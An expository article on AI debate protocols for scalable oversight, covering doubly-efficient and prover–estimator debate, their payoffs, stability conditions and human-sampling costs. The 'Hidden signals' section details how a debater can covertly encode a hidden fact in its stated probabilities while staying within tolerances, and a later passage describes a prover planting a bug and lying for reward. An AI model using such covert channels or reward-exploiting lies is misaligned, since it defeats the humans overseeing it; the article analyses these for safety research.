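A contract with 1,000 passages might pass only if a reader accepts every one. If readers are certain to accept each passage, the contract always passes. If each passage has a 99.9% chance of acceptance, the contract passes with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point per passage can reverse the likely outcome.

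The theorem therefore needs a limit on how sensitive M is to such errors. M is *K-Lipschitz* at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × (the largest gap between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any one question).

If the probabilities all change by at most one percentage point, M's chance of outputting 1 changes by less than K percentage points. Every program with T steps has a K of at most about T, but some have a much smaller K. The last column of the table matters because the number of human judgements in a dispute grows as K².

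| What M does with T judgements | K | K² when T is a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks one of the T questions at random and returns the answer | About 1 | 1 |
| Takes a majority vote when each answer is "yes" with probability 70% | At most about 5 | 25 |
| Takes a majority vote when people are almost evenly split | About 0.8√T | 640,000 |
| Returns 1 only if all T answers are "yes", when people nearly always say "yes" | Near T | 1,000,000,000,000 |

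In a close vote, one of the T votes changes the majority only if the others tie, which happens with probability about 0.8/√T. Shifting every vote's probability of being "yes" by a small amount δ therefore changes the probability of a "yes" majority by about T × δ × 0.8/√T, or 0.8√T × δ. When 70% of people would say "yes", that share has to fall by 20 points before the majority is in doubt, however many people vote.

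Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras defend the condition by comparing two statistics about a population. Small errors in people's answers hardly affect the average, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Any real survey has small errors, so they consider asking for the second statistic almost meaningless. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes a comparable assumption, that the output should stay the same if a few human answers change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a similar property, called ρ-stability, of recursive arguments.

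This defence is less convincing for tasks in which every part has to be right. Contracts, the original motivation for doubly-efficient debate, are one example, since checking that every passage is acceptable gives a K near T. A designer can often lower K by having the program consult more people. If a panel of five reads each of the 1,000 passages and the majority decides, K falls from nearly 1,000 to about 15, because a passage now fails only when at least three readers reject it. This doesn't help with passages that divide readers evenly.

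### The protocol

A claims that M outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. The debaters go through M's steps in order and build a transcript one bit at a time. The accuracy they need depends on a parameter D, which is 150K rounded up. Each round has four steps.

1. A states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the earlier entries that it depends on. When M asks whether study 12 has a clear flaw, an honest A predicts a large number of human answers and states the fraction that say "yes", for example 0.75.
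2. The debaters flip a coin together. A asks a fresh copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a fresh copy of A for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. A writes 1 if the result is at most the stated probability, and 0 otherwise. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the transcript records that study 12 has a flaw, and M leaves the study out.
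4. B makes its own estimate of the probability. It aborts the debate if the two estimates differ by at least 1/(2D), and otherwise lets the debate go on.

If B never aborts, the judge outputs the last entry of the transcript, which is M's verdict. If B aborts, the judge asks people the disputed question 192 × D² × ln 100 times. A loses if the fraction of "yes" answers differs from the probability A stated by 1/(4D) or more, and wins otherwise. A dispute about a step of ordinary computation needs no human answers, because the judge can run that step.

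The joint coin flip stops A from picking convenient answers. Neither copy can see the other's number, so the result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, whatever the other number is.

If A is dishonest and B is honest, the outcome depends on how far A's stated probability is from the true one. The middle column gives the error in percentage points for K = 1, where D is 150.

| A's error | When K = 1 | Result |
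| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3/(8D) | Below 0.25 points | B almost certainly lets it pass, and it is too small to matter |
| From 3/(8D) to 3/(4D) | 0.25 to 0.5 points | B may abort, and A then almost certainly loses; if B lets it pass, it is still too small to matter |
| 3/(4D) or more | At least 0.5 points | B almost certainly aborts, and A almost certainly loses |

B aborts at a larger gap than the judge's threshold, which leaves room for sampling error in both estimates. If B measures a gap of 1/(2D), the judge will almost certainly find one of at least 1/(4D).

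The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of the errors that B lets pass. They are all smaller than 1/D, so the transcript is a fair run of M with a slightly different oracle. This changes the probability of the final verdict by less than K/D, which is at most 1/150. When the true answer is "yes", an honest A wins with a probability of about 63%, which is M's success rate of 2/3 minus small losses from this effect and from sampling error. When the answer is "no", a dishonest A wins with a probability of at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

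Theorem 6.2 rounds these to completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explained that the exact figures don't matter as long as the honest side wins more than half the time, because the majority result of repeated debates is more reliable than a single result. For example, an honest debater who wins 60% of single debates has a 99% chance of winning the majority of about 130 debates.

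The judge makes O(K²) queries and runs in O(K² + l log T) time, where l is again the length of a query. Each honest debater runs in O(K² T log T) time. Running M directly would take at most T human judgements, so debate can save human work only if K² is well below T. A majority vote on a close question saves nothing, because K² is already about 0.64T. Debate saves the most when K stays constant as tasks grow longer.

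Theorem 7.2 gives the same bounds when A has to propose the plan as well as carry it out. It covers the class MA with access to human judgement, so the program that checks A's plan may use randomness. When M checks that every step of the plan is clearly correct, every answer must again be "yes", so K could be large without panels.

### What the constants come to

The number of human judgements behind the O-notation can be very large. With K = 1 and D = 150, the judge draws 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million human judgements, to settle one dispute. The judge needs this many because the tolerance is narrow. If A says that 75% of reviewers would see a flaw in study 12, the measured fraction has to fall between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

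An honest debater draws 192 × D² × ln(100T) samples at each step that needs a judgement, or about 80 million predicted answers per judgement in a task of a million steps. The 100 judgements in the meta-analysis would take 8 billion predictions, and a program with a judgement at each of its million steps would take 80 trillion. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly wouldn't need to sample, but its estimate of how reviewers divide on each study would have to be correct to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

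One dispute under the printed protocol therefore requires 200,000 times as much human work as asking people directly about all 100 studies. Even with K = 1, the protocol saves work only on tasks that need more than 20 million judgements. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the honest debater's extra computation as at most a logarithmic factor. That holds here when K is constant, but the logarithm is multiplied by 4.32 million.

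Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did not optimise these constants. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that the judge could be equally reliable with a sixth of the samples, or about 3.3 million. D could also be several times smaller, because its printed value uses only a tenth of the 1/15 gap between M's success rate of 2/3 and the required 3/5. Since the number of samples grows as D², tightening both the sampling bound and D would probably reduce a dispute to tens of thousands of judgements. That is still hundreds of times more than the meta-analysis needs without debate.

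Irving also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, mainly to learn Lean, and released it with the original work in November 2023. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* advises readers to "trust the formalized constants" if unsure. The formal protocol replaces the joint coin flip with an outside source of randomness. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the formal proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory or other running time.

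The formal version is slightly stronger in one respect, because the Lean definition of K fixes the input. K then measures only how sensitive M is on the question under debate. The printed definition covers every input M might receive, so one closely divided question can raise K for all of them. Under the Lean definition, a lopsided vote can have a K of about 5 even if M is much more sensitive on another question.

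### Hidden signals in a correct debate

A debater can argue for the right answer, stay within the protocol's tolerances and still have some freedom in the exact probabilities it states. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, proved that debater A can use this freedom to send a hidden signal. In their example, debater A can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

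In the formal version, A knows a hidden yes-or-no fact Q. It adds a small amount Δ to every probability it states if Q is true, and subtracts Δ if Q is false. As long as Δ is below 1/(16D), A's chance of beating an honest B stays within about 1.3 percentage points of M's chance of outputting 1. The information about Q in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling. The paper's discussion gives the growth as ΔT, but the theorem and its proof have Δ²T. The result assumes that Q is initially uncertain and that each step has a true probability between 1% and 99%, so steps of ordinary computation don't contribute to the leak.

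With K = 1, the largest Δ this result allows is 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. For the 100 judgements in the meta-analysis, Δ²T is then about 0.00002, and almost nothing leaks. Δ²T reaches 1 after about 6 million uncertain steps. The printed protocol starts to save human work at 20 million judgements, where Δ²T is about 3.5. If Q was equally likely to be true or false, the bound on the leak then guarantees about 0.3 bits, out of the one bit that would reveal Q completely. The 6 million and 20 million thresholds both grow as K², so a task long enough for the printed protocol to save human work is also long enough for a substantial leak.

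The leak is less worrying if nobody reads the transcript. Holland and colleagues assume that the judge sees all of it when B doesn't abort, but the judge needs only the last entry. A reader would also need to know the true probabilities very precisely to notice a shift of 0.04 points. People are unlikely to know them that well, though another AI with access to stored transcripts might. The probabilities that A states reveal more than the entries picked by coin flips. An average of R samples is always a multiple of 1/R, and for most values of Δ the numbers A can reach by adding Δ differ from those it can reach by subtracting it, so anyone who sees every digit of one stated probability can work out Q. Holland and colleagues suggest changing the precision of the reports as a possible remedy, but leave its effects for later analysis.

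They do analyse a different remedy, in which B can also object to a drift over the last W rounds. The judge then re-estimates all W probabilities and checks whether A's errors consistently lean one way. An honest A still wins at least 3/5 of the time when the answer is "yes", but an A that shifts every probability by 1/(D√W) or more wins at most one time in 150. To catch a shift as small as 1/(16D), W must be at least 256. If all those rounds involve human judgement and K = 1, one drift challenge takes about 11 billion judgements. The check works only against signals that lean the same way for many rounds.

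### Errors that most people share

Random disagreement averages out over many answers, but a mistake that most people make does not. An honest A still has to reproduce that mistake, as in the protocols for a consistent judge. If 90% of reviewers overlook a flaw in a study, more sampling only gives the judge a more precise estimate of the 10% who see it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. The version published at ICML also suggests separating randomness inherent in a question from uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge.

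There is evidence that shared mistakes matter for AI oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. They reanalysed earlier work where simple oversight methods had seemed to work, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. In 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argued that training makes the problem worse because optimisation removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they are least likely to catch.

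Irving (2025) proposed a partial answer in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all possible questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any such set of questions.

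If ε is 1% and the 100 questions in the meta-analysis are the only ones that count, Bob can reverse one judgement, and Alice wins only if the conclusion holds whichever judgement about a study he reverses. But if the 1% applies to all the questions people normally answer, these 100 are a tiny share, and Bob can reverse the judgements on all of them. Measuring ε on everyday questions also gives little protection against real errors, because trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely face and usually get wrong. Irving notes that developers can watch trained debaters to find out which questions debates produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

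Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could set or check ε when many questions have no known right answers to compare with. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, he suggested, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by whether the system still makes progress, and people's real error rate could be higher.

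Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving would use a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever a question comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether Bob rejects the human answer. The judge tests Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff has to work out his policy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving did not know how to let him develop it during the debate, because different branches of an argument can ask overlapping questions. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computation. Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Irving expected some useful guarantee to survive, "but not with confidence".

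## The rules and payoffs of prover–estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate excludes arguments that are too long to write out. Recursive debate can handle them, because the debaters pursue one subclaim at a time and leave the rest unwritten. However, a dishonest debater can win a recursive debate with an obfuscated argument. Prover–estimator debate is meant to keep the benefits of recursion without that weakness.

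In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described recursive debate as a tree that one debater has in mind, which the other debater moves down to look for a flawed leaf. In the factoring example, the second debater fails because he has to choose a branch and can't tell which one is bad. Prover–estimator debate gives that choice to the other debater, the prover Alice, who also answers the question and splits claims into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true.

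### Splitting a claim into subclaims

A *recursive decomposition* of depth d and width q breaks a claim into q subclaims, then breaks each of those into q more, for d levels, until one human judgement can settle each remaining claim. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, separate this into a tree of claims, which usually grows as the debate goes on, and a simple combining rule that everyone agrees on before the debate. The rule takes a claim, its q subclaims and an answer to each, and returns an answer to the claim. If the answers to the subclaims are right, the answer to the claim must be right too. For example, the rule might count a claim as true if all its subclaims are true, or if most of them are. The rule may also reject a split that is too hard to check, in which case the debater who proposed it loses.

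The transcript of a program gives a simple example. Suppose the program takes 2²⁰ steps. The claim "all these steps are correct" splits into the same claim about the first half and about the second half, and it is true if both halves are. This decomposition has width 2 and depth 20. A claim at level k covers 2^k consecutive steps, and the 1,048,576 leaves are single steps. (It illustrates the definition well but suits the protocol badly, since one wrong step makes the top claim false.)

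A full tree has q^d leaves, and a person checking the whole argument would need to read them all. With width q = 3 and depth d = 10, that is 59,049 leaves, but a debate that follows one path raises only 30 subclaims. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could already reduce the human work on such a tree to one judgement. But the debaters would still need time proportional to q^d, because they would have to go through the whole tree.

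### The moves in order

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the protocol in July 2026. The corrected rules use a number r = 1/ρ, which is below 1, where ρ measures how much errors in the subclaims can add up in the parent claim. The rounds count down from d to 0, and Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

The debate opens with three steps:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false.
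2. Bob states the probability p that it is true.
3. A trusted source of randomness draws "true" with probability p and "false" otherwise. Alice receives r^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer, and nothing if it doesn't.

Each round k, from d down to 1, then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0). She also splits the claim into q subclaims.
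2. Bob states a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false among the q subclaims.
3. A trusted random draw picks one combination from that distribution, and the combining rule turns it into an outcome for the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. Alice receives r^k × (her +1, −1 or 0) × (outcome − p).
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. The probability that Bob's distribution gives it becomes the new p.

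In round 0, Alice again says whether p is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0). A fresh copy of Alice, which can't see the debate, supplies the small piece of the argument that the claim is about, so Alice can't change that piece to suit the dispute. A person judges it, and Alice receives her number × (outcome − p), this time at full stakes.

An older description of the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), is still in circulation. It numbers the rounds upwards, uses a ratio r greater than 2, and lists no reward for the opening answer.

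### What the payoffs deter

The opening reward gives Alice a reason to answer truthfully. If Bob's probabilities are all accurate, Alice earns nothing on average in the later rounds, whether or not her opening answer was truthful. That answer then affects her payoff only through the opening reward, which she receives if she agrees with Bob and loses if she doesn't.

Bob could deny Alice this reward by giving a true claim a low probability. The rewards in rounds d to 1 make that risky, because they compare his probability for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. If he gives the claim 0.4 and then gives every subclaim 1, the outcome is 1, and Alice receives the difference if she said 0.4 was too low. She has to name the direction of his error before she sees his new probabilities, and she loses reward if she names the wrong one, which discourages her from objecting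 at random.

Bob could also lie with probabilities that fit together at every level. The human check is meant to catch this by comparing his last probability with an answer he doesn't control. The check is more effective because Alice chooses the path. If she knows the true answers, she can pursue the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

### A debate about three trials

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether at least two of three trials are sound and show that caffeine improves exam results. The main claim splits into three subclaims, and for each trial, the subclaim is that the trial is sound and shows the effect. This is one level of splitting, so d = 1. A person can judge any one subclaim directly. All three subclaims are true, so the main claim is also true.

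The majority rule fails only if at least two subclaims are false. If each is false with probability ε, the average number of false subclaims is 3ε, so the probability that two or more are false is at most 3ε/2. This gives ρ = 1.5 and r = 2/3. The opening reward is r² = 4/9, the stakes in round 1 are 2/3, and the stakes in the human check are 1.

Alice plays honestly. She answers "true", says in both rounds that Bob's probability is too low, and pursues the subclaim he has misjudged most. If Bob is honest too, he gives every claim a probability of 1. Alice receives the opening reward of 4/9, or about 0.444. Her objections then don't change her payoff, because every outcome and every p equals 1.

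Now suppose Bob says 0.4 for the main claim. Alice's expected opening reward falls to 0.4 × 4/9, or about 0.178. Bob next has to assess the three trials without revealing that his first estimate was wrong. He says that all three subclaims are true with probability 0.4, and that exactly one is true with probability 0.6, each equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, while the majority is true with probability 0.4, as he said before. He loses nothing in round 1 by being consistent. But Alice picks any trial, says that 0.6 is too low, and the person judges the subclaim true. She receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, for a total of about 0.578.

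After saying 0.4, Bob could also give each subclaim 0.6 but treat the three as independent. The majority would then be true with probability 0.648, and Alice could gain from the gap between that and 0.4. Or Bob could stop lying and say 1 for each subclaim.

| Alice's expected payoff | Honest Bob | 0.4, then 0.6 each, correlated | 0.4, then 0.6 each, independent | 0.4, then 1 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
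| Opening reward | 0.444 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.400 |
| Human check | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Total | 0.444 | 0.578 | 0.743 | 0.578 |

Bob wants to minimize Alice's total, so he does best by being honest. In this game, an error of size e in his opening probability raises her expected payoff by at least 2e/9. If Alice lies and answers "false" while Bob is honest, she gets zero, which is 4/9 less than she gets by telling the truth.

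These figures are averages, and the payoffs in single debates vary because of the random draws. In the second column, Alice's payoff from one debate can be anywhere from about 0.13 to 1.24. The lower figure is well below what she would have received against an honest Bob, so training has to rely on many debates.

### Why the stakes rise

If all the stakes in the caffeine debate were 1, Bob would benefit from the correlated lie. Alice would receive 1 if he were honest but only 0.8 if he lied, with 0.4 from the opening and 0.4 from the human check. The lie would lower her payoff by 0.6 at the opening and raise it by only 0.4 at the human check.

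Bob loses less by lying because his error shrinks from the main claim to the subclaims. He is wrong by 0.6 about the main claim, but he needs to be wrong by only 0.4 about each subclaim to make the two levels agree. The ratio of these errors, ρ, is 1.5. In a deeper debate, he could shrink the error at every level until the person saw one too small to matter.

Raising the stakes by a factor of ρ, or 1/r, at each level cancels the shrinkage. The table's rows for round 1 and the human check show this for the abandoned lie and the correlated one. Bob loses 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 if he returns to the truth in round 1, and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 if he keeps lying until the human check, so waiting doesn't help him. The loss he avoids at the opening is always smaller, here 4/9 × 0.6, or about 0.27, because the stakes there are lower by another factor of ρ. The same argument works at any depth if Alice's decomposition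 is stable enough for the chosen ρ.

The drawback is that the opening reward, the part of Alice's payoff for giving the right answer, shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 1.5 and ten levels, it is (2/3)^11, or about 0.012, compared with stakes of 1 in the human check.

### Code that nobody understands

Brown-Cohen and Irving use code review as an everyday example of obfuscation. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and most likely the programmer can't either.

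A simplified version of their example shows how the payoffs handle this. Suppose the function has ten parts and exactly one is broken, but neither debater can tell which. Alice claims that the function works, which would require all ten parts to work. Bob gives that claim a probability of 0 and gives each part a 0.9 probability of working, since each is equally likely to be the broken one. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in round 1. She then has to pick a part. If she says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. If she says that it is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. If she had admitted that the function was broken, she would have received the opening reward.

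Bob never finds the bug, but in prover–estimator debate he only has to be about as uncertain as the situation warrants. In ordinary recursive debate, he would have had to pick the broken part himself and would have lost nine times out of ten. Showing how he can find suitable probabilities in harder cases, where the doubt isn't spread evenly, requires a separate proof.

Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. The payoffs can then reward Alice for lying. Suppose she has planted a bug in some code, and Bob thinks the code almost certainly works. If Alice says it works, she will probably collect the opening reward. She can then say that Bob's probability is too high, lead the debate to the bug, and collect another reward when a person sees it. The rules don't require her later objections to agree with her opening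 answer.

Irving replied that the protocol is for debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can also look at her reasoning or context. He expected a very different or stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Even if a developer starts both debaters from the same model, they then train for different roles, so someone would have to check that Bob still knows what Alice knows.

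Alice's control over the subclaims also helps her if human judges make systematic mistakes. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined judges who find positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. Bob could predict their biased answers, but those answers may contradict each other. Alice could then catch him either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. This is harder for Bob to avoid because Alice words her subclaims after hearing his probability for the parent claim. If he says 0.5, she can call it too low and choose wording that judges will accept, or call it too high and choose wording that they will reject.

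Irving treated this as a problem with what the debate is meant to compute. A debate is a faster way to evaluate an enormous tree of human judgements, so if biased people would get the wrong result from the whole tree, debate won't correct it. He thought other protocols might still tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

### The prover leads and the estimator follows

The guarantee for prover–estimator debate concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given that the follower will then choose its best reply. Alice, the leader, commits to how she would answer, split and object on every question, and Bob then chooses his strategy. Within each debate, they still take turns.

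The order matters because Bob often can't work out the true answers, so he can only choose probabilities that Alice, using her methods, can't distinguish from the true answers on average. Which probabilities work depends on those methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every Alice there is a suitable Bob who needs a limited amount of extra computation, but they don't prove that a single Bob works against every Alice. If Bob had to commit first, a new Alice could look for subclaims that he misjudges and build her arguments around them.

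In related work on prover–verifier games, one model tries to convince another, the verifier, of an answer, and the verifier commits to a strategy first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) shows that with this order, equilibrium play gives a complete and sound way to check proofs. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the order and adds a separate model that translates a solver's output. A verifier can safely commit first if it has a test that no false proof can pass. Bob has no such test for an obfuscated argument, so he needs to know which Alice he is facing.

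The equilibrium theorem requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her decomposition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call A-provability, and that the decomposition is ρ-stable. If both conditions hold on nearly all questions and both debaters play close to their best, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small number that sets how strict the conditions are.

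The 5ε comes from comparing Alice's payoffs, measured in units of the opening reward. If she commits to honesty, she can expect at least 1 − 2ε, where the 2ε allows for questions on which one of the conditions fails. If she answers a fraction γ of questions wrongly, a Bob who replies well can limit her to 1 − γ + ε, where the ε allows for small errors in his probabilities. Each debater may also fall short of ideal play by up to ε. Alice can therefore keep lying on a fraction γ of questions only if 1 − γ + 2ε is at least 1 − 3ε, so γ is at most 5ε. If ε is 1%, Alice is right on at least 95% of questions.

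The conditions become stricter as the debate gets deeper, because each may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. In the caffeine debate, with ε at 1%, that is about one question in 225. With the same ε and ρ but ten levels, it is about one in 8,650. The guarantee is an average over the questions used in training, so it doesn't show which questions Alice gets wrong.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, consider the leader–follower guarantee much weaker than a *dominant strategy*, which is best whatever the opponent does. They expect training towards dominant strategies to be more stable and easier to carry out. Their own protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters on the same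 class of problems.

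## Stability: what an honest prover's argument must satisfy

In prover–estimator debate, an honest Alice should be able to earn the full opening reward on average, whatever Bob does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can if her argument meets two conditions. She must know the answers to the subclaims she raises (A-provability), and small errors about those subclaims must not add up to a large error about the claim they support (ρ-stability). Most of the disagreement about the protocol concerns stability, because some true claims may have no stable argument.

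### What Alice has to know

The A in "A-provability" stands for the set of strategies available to the prover, such as everything a model of a given size can compute. A decomposition is A-provable if a single strategy in that set answers the main claim and every subclaim in the tree correctly, and can supply each small piece of the argument that a person might have to judge. Alice must be ready for every path down the tree, because Bob's probabilities determine which path is worth following.

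The list of intervals in the factoring example fails this condition, because an honest Alice can't say which interval contains a factor.

Without A-provability, stability would be too easy to achieve. In a comment on the 2025 description of the protocol, Irving noted that one could rewrite any problem as a polynomial over a finite field, much as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and treat the polynomial's many values as independent evidence. A prover with limited computation generally couldn't compute those values, so an honest Alice couldn't use them as evidence.

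### How much errors may grow

Let z* be the true answers to the q subclaims and f the combining rule. Bob states a joint distribution D over the possible answers z. The split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever D gives each single subclaim the wrong answer with probability at most ε,

P[f(z) ≠ f(z*)] ≤ ρε.

The condition covers every distribution that meets the limit on single subclaims, including those with correlated errors. In the caffeine debate, ρ was 1.5, so if Bob's probabilities are consistent, his error about the main claim is at most 1.5 times his largest error about a trial.

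An argument stable for one value of ρ is also stable for any larger value. The designer fixes ρ before the debate, and honest Alice needs an argument whose splits all stay within that limit.

### Why an honest Alice can't lose by Bob's lies

Alice's honest strategy is to answer the main claim truthfully. In each round, if the current claim is true, she says that Bob's probability for it is too low, and if it is false, she says that his probability is too high. She then pursues the subclaim on which he is most wrong.

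Bob's error in round k, e_k, is the distance between his probability for that round's claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 or 0. His error about the main claim is e_d. Alice's expected payoff has three parts.

- **The opening.** The draw matches her true answer with probability 1 − e_d, so she receives r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d).
- **Round k, from d down to 1.** She pursues the subclaim with the largest error, e_(k−1), so Bob is wrong about every other subclaim by at most that much. By stability, the outcome he implies for the current claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × e_(k−1). His earlier probability for that claim was wrong by e_k. Alice has named the right direction, so she receives at least r^k × (e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)). Since r = 1/ρ, this equals r^k × e_k − r^(k−1) × e_(k−1).
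- **The human check.** The person gives the true answer, and Alice receives e_0.

In the sum over the rounds, each subtracted term cancels against the next round's gain:

(r^d e_d − r^(d−1) e_(d−1)) + (r^(d−1) e_(d−1) − r^(d−2) e_(d−2)) + … + (r e_1 − e_0) + e_0 = r^d e_d.

Only Bob's first error is left. With the opening reward included, Alice's total is at least

r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e_d.

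Against an honest Bob she would receive r^(d+1). Bob therefore gains at most (r^(d+1) − r^d) × e_d by lying, which is never positive because r is at most 1. If r equals 1, the gain is zero and Bob loses nothing by lying, so the designer sets ρ above 1.

We can illustrate the cancellation numerically by adding a second level to the caffeine debate. Suppose Bob is wrong by 0.6 about the main claim. With ρ = 1.5, he can stay consistent by being wrong by 0.4 about each subclaim and by about 0.267 about each of their subclaims. Alice gains nothing in the two middle rounds and loses 0.178 (8/27 × 0.6) of her opening reward. The human check then gives her 0.267, so her net gain is 0.089, which matches the formula's (r² − r³) × 0.6.

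The proof puts no limit on Bob's computation. If both conditions hold, a Bob who can solve any problem at all still can't push an honest Alice below r^(d+1). (The proof for a dishonest Alice does depend on how much Bob can compute.)

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Finding ρ for a particular split means finding the most damage Bob could do with small errors. This is measured by *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists already used for other purposes. According to *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), Tal introduced it in 2013.

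A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all their answers at once reverses the answer to the parent claim. Each sensitive block B gets a nonnegative weight w_B, and for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is the largest total these weights can have.

Bob is allowed to be wrong about each subclaim with probability at most ε. His best lie uses those weights: he picks at most one block to get wrong, choosing block B with probability ε × w_B, and otherwise tells the truth. The rule on the weights keeps his error probability on every subclaim within ε, and he gets the parent claim wrong with probability ε times the total weight. No other lie within the limit gives a higher probability of error on the parent claim, so the smallest ρ for which the split is stable equals the fractional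 block sensitivity.

An upper bound on ρ also has a short proof. Each subclaim i gets a weight t_i ≥ 0, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The expected weight of Bob's wrong answers is at most ε times the sum of all t_i. He needs a weight of at least 1 to reverse the parent claim, so he succeeds with probability at most ε times that sum. The smallest possible sum is again the fractional block sensitivity, because the two calculations are dual linear programmes, which have the same optimum.

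For a majority of three when all three subclaims are true, any two wrong answers reverse the result, so a weight of 1/2 on each subclaim is enough, and the weights sum to 1.5. For an AND, which requires all q subclaims to be true, a single wrong answer reverses the result, so each subclaim needs a weight of 1 and ρ = q.

| Combining rule | True answers | What reverses the result | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
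| All q must be true (AND) | All true | Any 1 | q |
| All q must be true (AND) | Some false | All the false ones together | 1 |
| The number of true subclaims is even | Any | Any 1 | q |
| Majority of 3 | 3 true | Any 2 | 1.5 |
| Majority of 3 | 2 true | Either of the 2 | 2 |
| Majority of 99 | 99 true | Any 50 | 1.98 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 true | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.88 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | Any 1 of the 50 | 50 |

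In a large vote where a share s of the subclaims is true, ρ is about s/(s − ½). That gives 4 when s is two-thirds, the figure Li and colleagues use, and 11 when s is 55%. To explain the 4, they give an example in which Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a research literature support a claim. If the majority is against her, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in favour. An opponent who picks one of her supporting papers at random then has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, misreporting a single paper could be enough to reverse the majority, and the opponent's chance falls to one in 50.

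A rule cannot have a ρ below 1 if some set of wrong answers can reverse its result, because Bob can get that whole set wrong with probability ε.

### Proofs and pooled evidence

Suppose a theorem depends on 1,000 steps and every step is correct. Bob can give the theorem a probability of 0 and still give each step a 99.9% chance of being correct, by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and that he has no idea which. His probabilities are consistent, and when a person checks a step, his estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points. Arranging the proof as a tree doesn't help. With three levels and ten parts at each split, ρ is 10 at each split, and errors can still grow by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 from a single step to the theorem.

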